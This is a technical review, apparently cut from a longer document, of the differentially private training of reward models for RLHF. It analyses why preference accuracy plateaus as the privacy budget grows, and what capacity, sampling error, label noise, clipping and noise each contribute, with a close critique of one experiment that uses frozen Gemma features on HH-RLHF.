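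η · ( b² + d/n + d/(n²ε²) ),

where b² is the mean squared difference between the best head's reward and the true one. Cho and Sun don't state this version, but it follows from their argument. The new term depends on neither n nor ε, so it sets a floor under the bound. The privacy term still has the factor of d hidden in λ.

Other proofs rely more heavily on realizability. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* starts from the inequality that the fitted reward makes the randomised choices at least as probable as the true reward does. This is guaranteed only if the true reward is in the model class. Otherwise, the true reward may make the choices more probable than any reward in the class does, and in that case the inequality fails.

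*On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an explicit condition on approximation error throughout its analysis and treats realizability as a special case. When the reward is linear in the features, the condition reduces to the estimation error of a linear regression. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) goes beyond linear models but still assumes realizability for some of its results. It has separate terms for statistical and privacy error. For an infinite class, the statistical term depends on the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given precision.

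### Why the best class depends on the budget

A larger class has lower capacity error, but it has more parameters for training to estimate and for the noise to disturb. This trade-off is easy to calculate for the method that Ma and colleagues analyse, which divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average label in each box. More boxes mean a larger class.

Suppose there are d features, s of them private, and the method divides each feature's range into t intervals, creating tᵈ boxes. If the true function changes at most in proportion to distance, it varies by about 1/t within a box, so the squared capacity error is about 1/t². Each box holds about n/tᵈ records, which gives a sampling error of about tᵈ/n. The privacy error is about tᵈ⁺ˢ/(nε²). It grows faster with t than the sampling error does because people have to hide which private intervals they are in, so everyone whose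 public features match a box adds noise to its average, though only a small share of them belong in it.

The table adds up the three errors for 10,000 people with one public and one private feature, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Intervals per feature | Capacity error alone | Total at ε = 0.1 | Total at ε = 0.5 | Total at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
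| 4 | 0.063 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 5.142 | 0.227 | 0.025 |

The best number of intervals is two at ε = 0.1, four at ε = 0.5 and eight at ε = 4. With two intervals, the error hardly changes above ε = 0.5 because nearly all of it is capacity error, whereas with eight it falls by almost 90% between ε = 0.5 and ε = 4. The smaller class's error levels off at a smaller privacy budget, but at a higher value.

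Ma and colleagues saw part of this pattern in a simulation with 10,000 records, five features (two of them private) and ε = 4. As they divided the public features more finely, the error fell and then rose. Dividing each private feature into two intervals worked best.

For a linear head, with the factor of d restored, sampling and privacy error add up to roughly d/n + d²/(n²ε²). With 32,000 pairs, going from 500 features to 2,048 raises this sum by 0.048 + 0.0039/ε². If the extra features cut the capacity error by 0.1 in the same units, the larger head is better only when ε is above about 0.27. If they cut it by less than 0.048, the smaller head is better at every budget, even without privacy.

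The best model size also changes when developers train a whole language model privately. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and without noise. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. This is partly because private training needs very large batches to average out the noise. Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the batch size times the number of steps, so larger batches leave less computation for parameters. The result supports the claim that the best size depends on the privacy budget, but it doesn't measure how much the noise harms a larger model when computation is unlimited.

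### Why accuracy flattens

Preference accuracy depends only on the signs of reward differences, so its curve has a different shape from those for squared error. A model with normally distributed quantities gives an exact formula for accuracy.

Take two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ. One can draw them as the projections of a random point in a plane onto two directions separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The projections have opposite signs when it falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The signs therefore agree with probability

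1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Uncorrelated variables agree half the time. A correlation of 0.5 gives 66.7%, and it takes a correlation of 0.95 to reach 90%.

To apply this to preferences, write the score behind an annotator's choice as U + M + E. U is the part of the true reward difference that the head can represent, M is the part that its features miss, and E is the annotator's randomness. The annotator prefers the first response if the sum is positive. The learned reward difference is U + G + N, where G is sampling error and N is privacy noise. Assume that all five are independent and normal with mean zero, with variances u², m², v², g² and k²/ε² in the order U, M, E, G, N. The correlation between the annotator's score and the learned difference is then

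ρ(ε) = ρmax / √(1 + τ²/ε²),

where

ρmax = u² / √((u² + m² + v²)(u² + g²)) and τ = k / √(u² + g²).

ρmax is the correlation without privacy noise, and it sets the height of the plateau. τ is the budget at which privacy noise has the same variance as the rest of the learned difference. At ε = τ the correlation is 71% of its maximum.

For large ε, ρ(ε) is approximately ρmax · (1 − τ²/(2ε²)). Multiplying the lost correlation by the slope of the accuracy formula gives the shortfall from the plateau:

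ρmax τ² / ( 2π √(1 − ρmax²) · ε² ).

The square appears because the variances of independent errors add, and the correlation depends on the variance of the noise. Halving the noise's standard deviation cuts its variance to a quarter. The table shows the case ρmax = 0.5 and τ = 0.5.

| ε | Correlation | Accuracy | Shortfall from plateau, in points | Approximate shortfall from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
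| 0.25 | 0.224 | 57.2% | 9.5 | 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 61.5% | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 64.8% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 66.1% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 66.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| No privacy noise | 0.500 | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

Raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 adds more than four points of accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds less than half a point. With 8,000 test pairs, the total remaining gain after ε = 2 is about one standard error, so accuracy would probably appear to level off there in an experiment.

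Two of the assumptions are only approximately true. In the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator's randomness has a logistic distribution, which is close to normal but has heavier tails. Its standard deviation is about 1.81 in units of reward. The standard deviation of the privacy noise is only roughly proportional to 1/ε. For a single Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵, it falls by a factor of about 1.9 when ε rises from 1 to 2, and by a factor of about 6 when ε rises from 1 to 8. The last part of the curve therefore rises a little more slowly than the formula implies.

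### Why the shape of the curve can't identify the cause

The missed part of the reward, m², and the annotators' randomness, v², enter the formula only as a sum. With u² = 1 and no sampling error, ρmax is 0.5 whether the features miss a part with variance 3 and annotators are perfectly consistent, or the features miss nothing and the annotators' randomness has variance 3. Given the same privacy noise, accuracy is the same in both cases at every ε and plateaus at 66.7%.

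In the first case, though, better features could raise accuracy to 100%. In the second, the head has already learned the true reward, so no model could score higher on those labels. Sampling error with variance 3 also gives a ρmax of 0.5, but more preference pairs would reduce that error. Fitting the formula to an accuracy curve can therefore estimate ρmax and τ, but it can't show how much each cause contributes to ρmax.

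To identify the main source of error, an experiment has to change something other than ε. The next table gives the expected effect of each change on the height of the plateau when one source accounts for most of the mistakes. Switching privacy off means removing both noise and clipping while keeping the learning rate and the number of steps. Re-annotating means collecting several judgements for every training and test pair and combining them.

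| Main source of error | Switch privacy off | Add pairs | Enlarge the class | Re-annotate | Train longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Same | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Sampling | Same | Higher | Same or lower | Somewhat higher | Same or lower |
| Privacy noise | Higher | Higher | Usually lower | About the same | Same or lower |
| Clipping | Higher | About the same | Varies | About the same | About the same |
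| Label noise | Same | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| Optimisation | Same | About the same | Varies | About the same | Higher |

Training without privacy is a natural first test because it separates the effects of privacy noise and clipping from everything else. If accuracy rises, a run with clipping but no noise shows how much of the gain comes from removing each. If accuracy stays the same, model capacity, sampling, label noise or optimisation could explain the plateau.

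Enlarging the model class is a better test for capacity error when training is not private. At a fixed ε, extra parameters add noise, so accuracy could fall even if capacity error was the main problem. A failure to improve is also weaker evidence than an improvement, because the larger class may still lack the features it needs. In the example at the start of this section, adding the square of the length as a feature would enlarge the class but would not help the head tell which prompts need a short answer.

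Researchers can distinguish label noise from missing features by re-annotating the pairs, which changes v² but not m². In the case where label noise has variance 3, averaging scores from nine annotators per pair reduces the variance to 1/3. This raises ρmax from 0.5 to 0.87 and the same head's measured accuracy from 66.7% to 83.3%. In the missing-features case, re-annotation leaves both unchanged. A majority vote also reduces label noise, but it discards how strongly each annotator felt. Re-annotating the training pairs also reduces sampling error, so researchers who want to isolate label noise should re-annotate only the test pairs.

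In private training, taking more steps raises the noise needed at every step. McKenna and colleagues found that extra computation can bring almost no improvement unless ε or the dataset grows too. A private run that doesn't improve with more steps may therefore be limited by noise, even if the same run without privacy would keep improving.

Using a single learning rate for every ε can also mislead, because it adds a different amount of optimisation error at each point on the curve. McKenna and colleagues found that the best rate falls gradually as noise increases. *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on a privately trained version of Google's Gemma model, extends their work by testing seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level and modelling the best one.

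### When selection already needs noise

A curve can also flatten because the reward model's scores are too inaccurate to trust fully. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. When N is large, the chosen response often has a mistakenly high score. Random noise in the scores makes selection less sensitive to these errors and also hides the influence of any one training record.

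The method adds Gumbel noise with scale σ to the reward model's score r̂(y) for each of N candidate responses, then returns the response with the highest total. This is the same as picking candidate y with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)/σ). As N grows, the result approaches a policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/σ), where π₀ is the starting model. That is the optimal policy for KL-regularised alignment with η = 1/σ, so the noise has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from π₀.

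Let Δ be the most that any score can change when one training record changes. The selection satisfies ε-differential privacy if σ is at least 2Δ/ε. Jain and colleagues then bound the regret, which is how much less true reward the method earns than some target policy. For large N, it is at most of order

σK + q²/σ + q√K.

Here q is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from π₀. K measures how well π₀ covers the target policy. For example, if the target always gives a response that π₀ gives half the time, K is 2.

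The first term is the regret from ignoring useful differences between scores, and it grows with the noise. The second is the regret from relying on mistaken scores, and it shrinks as the noise grows. The two are equal at σ* = q/√K, where the bound is 3q√K. Earlier work proved that no selection method can guarantee regret below q√K/4, so the bound at this noise level is within a constant factor of the best possible.

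Privacy requires no more noise than σ* when

ε ≥ ε* = 2Δ√K / q.

Above this threshold, privacy requires no more noise than good selection already does. In an example from Jain and colleagues with q = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and K = 2, the threshold is about 0.8.

The benefit depends on keeping the noise at σ* even when a larger budget would allow less noise. In the example, the three terms add up to 1.74 at ε = 0.4 and 1.49 at ε = 0.8, but 5.4 at ε = 8, if the noise is always the minimum required for privacy. A developer who is allowed ε = 8 should therefore still use the noise level for ε = 0.8. The bound then stays flat above the threshold, and the actual privacy protection is stronger than required.

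Halving the reward model's error q doubles the threshold ε*, which fits the table of boxes. A reward model with a large capacity error plateaus at a small privacy budget because little of its signal is worth recovering, while a more accurate one keeps improving as the noise decreases.

Several assumptions limit the result. The formula for ε* requires the reward model's errors to be normally distributed over responses from π₀. Without this, Jain and colleagues still expect a threshold, but it has no simple formula, and trusting mistaken scores can do much more harm. The target policy must have a finite K, and Δ must be bounded. N must also be very large, because the required number of candidates grows as exp((R_max + q)/σ), where R_max is the highest possible true reward. At the best noise level in their example, this factor is about 230 if R_max is 1 and more than 2 billion if R_max is 5.

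K is also unknown in practice, so a developer can't check whether a budget is above the threshold. Jain and colleagues chose σ by trying several values on held-out data, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate noise level, as the theory predicts. They then picked from 4,096 candidate answers to school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.2% relative to the starting model, while noisy selection raised it by 0.3%. With a stronger reward model, ordinary best-of-N raised accuracy by 7.6% and noisy selection by 6.9%. These results support the claim that noise helps most when the reward model is poor, but they don't test the formula for ε*.

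Jain and colleagues start from an ordinary reward model and use some of the privacy budget on every answer, whereas Cho and Sun use their whole budget on training. At ε = 0.8 per answer, simple composition gives a total ε of 80 after 100 answers. Jain and colleagues also propose a second method, which controls the trust in the scores separately from the privacy noise, so a developer can tune it without knowing K. Its privacy loss depends on how many candidates it examines before accepting one. In a test with a total budget of 50, calculating the loss from the number of candidates examined, rather than from the worst case, let the method answer about three times as many questions.

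## An experiment with frozen language-model features

Cho and Sun froze Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google, and privately trained a linear head on its features. They attribute the resulting plateau in accuracy to limited capacity, but several other explanations fit their measurements about equally well.

### Set-up and results

The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Each record holds two versions of a conversation that differ in the assistant's last reply. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations. When they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful reply, and the dataset marks the less harmful one as preferred.

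Cho and Sun split the first 40,000 records of the training file into 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing. They cut each conversation to at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Gemma's final layer turned the result into 2,048 numbers. The head had one weight for each number plus a constant, for a total of 2,049 trained parameters. The constant doesn't affect which reply scores higher.

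Training used DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It made two passes through the data, or roughly 1,000 steps, in batches of about 64 pairs. The optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Each privacy budget had three runs with different random seeds.

| ε | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.93% | 0.51 points |
| 1 | 59.44% | 0.71 points |
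| 2 | 59.69% | 0.62 points |

Two methods that privately trained a small part of Gemma itself stayed between 51% and 54% at every budget.

Cho and Sun also used the head trained at ε = 1 to choose among Gemma's own replies to one test prompt, which asked for a company founder's phone number. With 2 or 4 candidates, the chosen reply contained a made-up number. With 8, 16 or 32 candidates, it was a refusal, which matches the preferences in the dataset. This is one example of the head working as intended and doesn't measure how often it does so.

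### The argument for a ceiling

A larger budget reduces the noise in training but doesn't let a linear head express new reward functions. If training had already found nearly the best weights at ε = 0.5, reducing the noise further could improve accuracy only slightly. Cho and Sun call the small rise "consistent with a capacity ceiling induced by the fixed backbone representation". They also infer that Gemma's features contain a strong preference signal and that a linear head can extract most of it with a small budget.

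A flat curve can have other causes, and Cho and Sun don't report results for a non-private run of the same head or for a richer head at the same ε. Accuracy of 59.7% is less than ten percentage points above guessing, so if the head has extracted most of the signal, the signal is not very strong.

### Did accuracy rise at all?

Accuracy rose by 0.76 points between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. With three seeds, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.29 and 0.36 points. If the runs at different budgets were independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.47 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of half a point to a rise of two points.

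The limited test set adds a standard error of about 0.55 points to each accuracy, close to the spread across seeds. If each seed used the same test pairs at all three budgets, much of this error would cancel in the comparison, and the evidence for the rise would be stronger than the interval suggests. Checking this requires the results for each seed, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations.

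The experiment also covers a narrow range of privacy budgets, with no runs below ε = 0.5, where accuracy should rise steeply, or above ε = 2.

### A larger budget removed less noise than it seems

DP-SGD adds noise to each batch's summed gradients, with a standard deviation equal to the clipping threshold times a number called the noise multiplier. For a single Gaussian release, the noise needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/ε. DP-SGD with small batches behaves differently because each record has only a 1 in 500 chance here of being in a given batch. This randomness gives some privacy by itself, and it also means that ε rises steeply once the noise multiplier drops below about 1.

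Cho and Sun's accounting method and settings require noise multipliers of about 1.2 at ε = 0.5, 0.9 at ε = 1 and 0.7 at ε = 2. Quadrupling the budget therefore reduced the noise by only about 40%, compared with 75% under a 1/ε rule.

Noise also falls slowly as the budget grows in other work on this dataset. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) trained linear reward models with DP-SGD and batches of four. Their noise multiplier was 0.620 at a total budget of ε = 1 and 0.412 at ε = 8, so increasing the budget eightfold reduced the multiplier by only about a third.

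Part of the flatness in Cho and Sun's curve may therefore be unrelated to the head, because reducing the noise can't improve accuracy much if the noise has hardly changed.

### Fitting the accuracy formula

The formula for accuracy from the previous section has two unknowns: ρmax, which sets the height of the plateau, and τ, the budget at which privacy noise is as large as the rest of the learned reward difference. The accuracies at ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 correspond to correlations of 0.277 and 0.300. Solving for the two unknowns gives

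ρmax ≈ 0.301 and τ ≈ 0.215.

The plateau is then 59.75%, only 0.06 percentage points above the result at ε = 2. The formula predicts 59.52% at ε = 1, close to the measured 59.44%.

That calculation assumes that noise falls as 1/ε. Using the noise multipliers instead gives a plateau of about 60.2% and a prediction of 59.4% at ε = 1. Both versions match the middle measurement to within a tenth of a point, far less than its standard error of 0.4, so the data can't show which is better. The first version leaves almost nothing to gain above ε = 2, while the second leaves about half a point.

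The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in the accuracies. Lowering the first accuracy by one standard error and raising the last by one standard error changes τ from 0.215 to 0.31 and the plateau from 59.75% to 60.2%. The opposite changes give a τ of 0.08 and a plateau of 59.3%.

If there is no sampling error, a ρmax of 0.301 means that the head captures about 9% of the variance in the scores behind annotators' choices. Even a precise fit can't show how much of the other 91% comes from missing features and how much from label noise, but the accuracy of other models on the same kind of data can help separate the two.

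### Other models on the same dataset

Gao and Yang compared a linear reward model with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than Gemma, after training all of GPT-2's weights. By default, their method takes its features from a frozen model that turns text into 1,024 numbers. The linear model's accuracy was 66%, compared with 62% for GPT-2. They tested on only 1,000 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and they don't say whether they trained this linear model privately.

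In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), five GPT-2 reward models, each trained for one pass over about 145,000 pairs, averaged 67% accuracy on the full test set. This is five points higher than the other GPT-2 result, which suggests that the details of training matter a good deal.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small number of new ones. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 72%. They then gave each model four extra measurements: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. This gain is surprisingly large, since all four measurements come from text the model had already read, and it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it heavily.

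*West-of-N* (2024) trained models to judge replies using only the test portions of the data, then scored the models on the training portions. Accuracy was 64.5% on the helpfulness data and 70.0% on the harmlessness data.

The harmlessness figure is probably the fairer comparison for Gemma. Oprea and Bâra reproduce the first rows of the public training file, which are about pranks and heavy drinking and look like harmlessness data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) counts 41,876 training prompts in the harmlessness part. If the file starts with that part, Cho and Sun's first 40,000 records are all or nearly all harmlessness data.

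| Model | Trained part | Accuracy | Points above 59.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Gao and Yang | All weights | 62% | 2 |
| Text-embedding model, Gao and Yang | Linear head | 66% | 6 |
| GPT-2, *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* | Reward model | 67% | 7 |
| Ten models, Oprea and Bâra | LoRA weights and head | 60–72% | 0 to 12 |
| Judge model, *West-of-N*, harmlessness | Reward model | 70.0% | 10 |

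These results make it unlikely that 59.7% is close to the best possible accuracy on the dataset. Gao and Yang's linear result also suggests that linear heads on frozen features can exceed 60%. If Cho and Sun's head reached a ceiling, the ceiling came from Gemma's final-layer features or from the way they prepared the text.

The comparisons don't show that there was such a ceiling, because the other models differ from Cho and Sun's head in more than capacity. Several were trained on four or five times as many pairs, and most were trained without clipping or noise.

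### How much could label noise explain?

Agreement between annotators roughly indicates how much label noise limits accuracy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement of 77% between researchers and annotators on summaries, and 72.6% between annotators on replies to instructions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators agreed on 70% of 209 comparisons, or 77% when ties were excluded. None of these figures is for HH-RLHF.

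The rate at which two people agree gives only a range for the highest possible accuracy. Suppose two annotators have the same probability of preferring a given reply, and they agree 72.6% of the time. If annotators split evenly on some pairs of replies and all agree on the rest, the best possible model matches a single annotator 72.6% of the time. If every pair is equally contentious, it does so about 84% of the time. The true figure lies between these two values, well above 60%.

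More direct evidence comes from models that judge HH-RLHF pairs. Label noise limits the accuracy any model can reach, so each model's accuracy is a lower bound on that limit, apart from luck on a small test set. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that scores from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with the human labels on 73.8% of 1,000 helpfulness test pairs and 79.1% of 1,000 harmlessness test pairs.

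In the normal model behind the accuracy formula, 79.1% accuracy requires a correlation of 0.79 with the annotators' scores, so at least 63% of the variance in those scores is predictable from the text rather than random. For helpfulness, at least 46% is predictable. Cho and Sun's head captured only about 9%, so label noise can't fully explain its low accuracy.

HH-RLHF may still be noisier than similar datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped some labels in four datasets and trained reward models on them. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF than for some of the others, which they take as a sign that its labels were noisier to begin with. They also found that the two replies in each HH-RLHF comparison are often very similar. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) identifies four kinds of noisy records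 in the dataset.

Some annotator errors do not lower the limit on accuracy. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that annotators were inconsistent in systematic ways. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A model can learn to predict systematic bias, so such bias makes the labels a worse guide to what people want without necessarily making them harder to predict.

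### Causes other than capacity

Sampling error could easily be larger than the whole rise that Cho and Sun measured. A rough estimate treats training as a least-squares fit to labels of +1 and −1. If the best head would be right 62.5% of the time with unlimited data, its scores would explain about 9.4% of the variance in the labels. Fitting 2,048 weights to 32,000 pairs adds random error to the scores, with a variance of about 2,048/32,000, or 6.4%, of the unexplained variance. This is 5.8% of the total variance in the labels, more than half as much as the signal. The error lowers the head's correlation with the annotators' scores from 0.38 to 0.30 and its accuracy to just under 60%.

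A head that could reach 62.5% with enough data might therefore plateau near 60% with 32,000 pairs. Stopping after two passes probably keeps the sampling error below this estimate, because the head has less time to fit chance patterns in the data. Data size also mattered in the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, where reward-model accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The 256-token limit may have removed some of the replies entirely. English text averages about four characters per token, so the limit is roughly 1,000 characters. Oprea and Bâra found that the preferred texts in the dataset have a mean length of 956 characters and a median of 739, which suggests that a sizeable minority exceed the limit. The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply, so if the software cuts text from the end, which is a common default, some pairs become identical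 and the head must give both versions the same score.

Cho and Sun don't say which end of the text they cut. If cutting made 10% of test pairs identical and every tie counted as a mistake, an overall accuracy of 59.7% would mean 66.3% on the remaining pairs. If ties counted as half right, it would mean 60.8%. Neither a larger privacy budget nor a richer head could recover replies that had been cut off.

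Clipping, which was inactive in Cho and Sun's simulations, may also have distorted the training in this experiment. They set the threshold to 1 and mention no rescaling of the features. If the 2,048 numbers in each feature vector have a typical size of 1, as they often do in language models, the vector has a length of about 45. When the weights start near zero, the gradient for a pair is half the difference between its two feature vectors, so clipping shrinks it whenever that difference is longer than 2, which would be true of all pairs except those with nearly identical features.

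When clipping reduces almost every pair's gradient to the same length, a pair that the head already ranks correctly can count as much as one it gets wrong. Training then settles on different weights from those that best fit the choices, whatever the privacy budget. If the features were scaled to a length of 0.5 or less, clipping would have no effect.

Training may also have been too short. At ε = 1, the noise added to each batch has a typical length of about 41. The 64 clipped gradients in a batch could add up to a length of 64 if they all pointed the same way. They mostly point in different directions, so the noise is probably larger than the signal in any one step. The signal emerges only over many steps, and training ran for about 1,000. A longer run without privacy could show whether the head still had room to improve.

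### Runs that would identify the cause

Most of the missing runs would take little compute, because Gemma is frozen and its features need to be computed only once. Training a head without privacy is then an ordinary logistic regression with 2,048 weights.

| Run | Result that would change the explanation |
|---|---|
| Same head with clipping but no noise, then with neither | A rise in the first run points to noise; a further rise in the second points to clipping |
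| Non-private head trained until its loss stops falling | A rise points to short training |
| Non-private heads trained on 8,000, 32,000 and 120,000 pairs | Accuracy that keeps rising points to sampling error |
| Only pairs that fit within 256 tokens, or a limit of 1,024 | A rise points to lost text |
| GPT-4's judgements of the same 8,000 test pairs | Accuracy near 60% would point to label noise |
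| Budgets of 0.1 and 8, with more seeds and shared test pairs | A clear rise from ε = 2 to ε = 8 would mean that the curve had not yet flattened |
| A richer head or different features, first without privacy and then at ε = 2 | A rise points to limited capacity |

If accuracy stayed near 60% in all the other runs and rose only in the last one, that would be strong evidence for a capacity ceiling. The last run could also show whether the limit comes from the linear head or the features. If a small neural network on the same 2,048 numbers did better than the linear head, the features would contain useful information that a weighted sum can't extract. If only new features helped, the information would be missing from Gemma's final layer.

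Features from a different layer might improve accuracy. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares simple classifiers trained on features from different parts of Gemma 3, a later family of models. Averaged over a set of text classification tasks, switching from the final layer to another fixed point in the network raised accuracy from 60.9% to 63.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.5% to 64.2% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The tasks didn't involve preferences or privacy, but a gain of two or three points would be about three times the rise that Cho and Sun obtained by quadrupling the budget.

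## Experiments that add noise to the training of the model's weights

Accuracy also flattens when private training can change weights inside the language model, often well below the level the same model reaches without privacy. Limited capacity can't explain such a gap, because the model has the same capacity in both runs. When private training does reach the non-private level, privacy no longer limits accuracy, but limited capacity is only one of several possible reasons why neither run does better.

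### Cho and Sun's baselines

Cho and Sun compared their linear head with two methods that privately train part of Gemma. Both methods add LoRA weights only to the attention layer of Gemma's last block. This gives 102,400 trained parameters, 50 times as many as in the linear head.

They test the same two methods as in their simulations, private DPO (DP-DPO) and a method they call DP-RLHF, which splits the data between a reward model and a policy. The policy stage of DP-RLHF is a simplified form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The table gives the mean accuracy over three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

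| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-DPO | 51.86% (1.05) | 51.92% (1.12) | 51.99% (1.20) |
| DP-RLHF | 53.02% (1.21) | 52.85% (1.59) | 52.82% (1.66) |

Neither method's accuracy changes by more than 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between seeds. A flat curve alone does not seem enough to show a capacity ceiling. These curves would imply a ceiling of about 52% for LoRA training, which is implausible because Oprea and Bâra's LoRA models reached 60% to 72% on the same dataset, though they used other models and a different way of scoring pairs.

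Noise is a more likely cause. DP-DPO uses the same batch size, number of passes and clipping threshold as the linear head, so it needs the same noise multiplier, about 0.9 at ε = 1. Because DP-DPO trains 102,400 parameters, the noise added to each batch has a typical length of about 290, compared with 41 for the linear head. The sum of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 64. At ε = 2 the noise is still about 220 long. Much of it points in directions that hardly affect preferences, and some cancels out over many steps, but a great deal of noise remains even when the budget is quadrupled.

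The curves could also be flat because Cho and Sun score these two methods by each reply's plain log-probability instead of DPO's implicit reward. Every extra token lowers the log-probability, so length strongly affects the score. If one reply is 20 tokens longer and each token lowers the log-probability by about 2, the extra length alone lowers that reply's score by about 40.

DPO usually moves log-probabilities by much less than that. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on this dataset without privacy, the average reward margin between the preferred and rejected replies was 0.39 with β = 0.1, so training had shifted the difference in log-probability by only about 4. Even a successfully trained model could therefore rank most pairs as it did before training and get a similar score. Cho and Sun don't report the untrained Gemma's score, which would show whether private training had changed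 anything.

These baselines can't show whether a richer reward model would beat the linear head, because they differ from it in the loss, the amount of noise and the scoring method as well as in capacity.

### A private run at ε = 16

Jiang and colleagues compared private and non-private training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO for one pass over HH-RLHF. The private run used DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 16 and a clipping threshold of 1.

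| Measure | Before training | DP-SGD, ε = 16 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on test pairs | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.62 |
| Average reward margin | 0 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Preference accuracy | Not defined | 55% | 64% |

Accuracy is undefined before training because DPO's implicit reward is then zero for every reply. The loss and the margin show that private training barely changed the model's preferences. Limited capacity, label noise and a shortage of data can't explain the nine-point gap, since both runs used the same model and pairs. Jiang and colleagues saw similar results with two other models of about the same size.

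The noise was much larger than the gradients. Each pair appeared in only one batch, so the privacy accounting allowed a fairly small noise multiplier of 0.37. But across 3 billion parameters, the noise in each batch had a typical length of about 20,000 times the clipping threshold, while the sum of the clipped gradients was at most 64 times the threshold.

The gradients may lie mostly in a few directions, in which case much of this noise would do little harm. Jiang and colleagues examined 32 gradients from the same model and found that 10 directions accounted for 62.5% of their total squared size and 20 directions for 89.2%. Gradients spread evenly over 32 directions would give 31% and 62.5%, so these were somewhat concentrated. But 32 gradients span at most 32 directions, so this sample can't show how many directions matter over the whole dataset.

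Jiang and colleagues also tried clipping thresholds of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and none gave a clear improvement. Clipping could still be harmful. If nearly every gradient is longer than the threshold, multiplying the threshold by ten makes both the clipped gradients and the noise ten times larger. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradients, so the factor of ten largely cancels. Once the threshold exceeds most gradients, raising it further only adds noise.

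Optimisation could also explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues used the learning rate, batch size of 64 and single pass that are standard for DPO, without tuning them for DP-SGD. McKenna and colleagues found that private training usually needs much larger batches. With batches of 4,096, a single pass would add noise 64 times less often, and the accumulated noise would be about eight times smaller relative to the gradients. A developer would also have to adjust the learning rate, because the run would have far fewer steps.

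The experiment tests only one budget, so it can't show where accuracy stops improving. It does show that a large ε doesn't guarantee low noise in a model with billions of trained weights. An accuracy of 55% at ε = 16 is very weak evidence about what Qwen can represent. Jiang and colleagues' own method, which protects only the preference labels, came much closer to the non-private result.

### How clipping bias persists as the budget grows

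The distortion from clipping is easiest to see without noise. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) gives an example in which a model with one parameter, x, is trained to match three records with values of −1, −1 and 2. The clipping threshold is 1. Near the solution, each record's gradient is x minus the record's value.

Without clipping, training settles at the average, x = 0, where the gradients are 1, 1 and −2 and add up to zero. Clipping shortens the last gradient to −1, so the sum becomes 1 and training moves x downwards. Whatever the budget, it stops at x = −0.5, where the gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. (The paper's general formula gives a distance of 2/3 from the optimum, but solving this case directly gives 1/2.)

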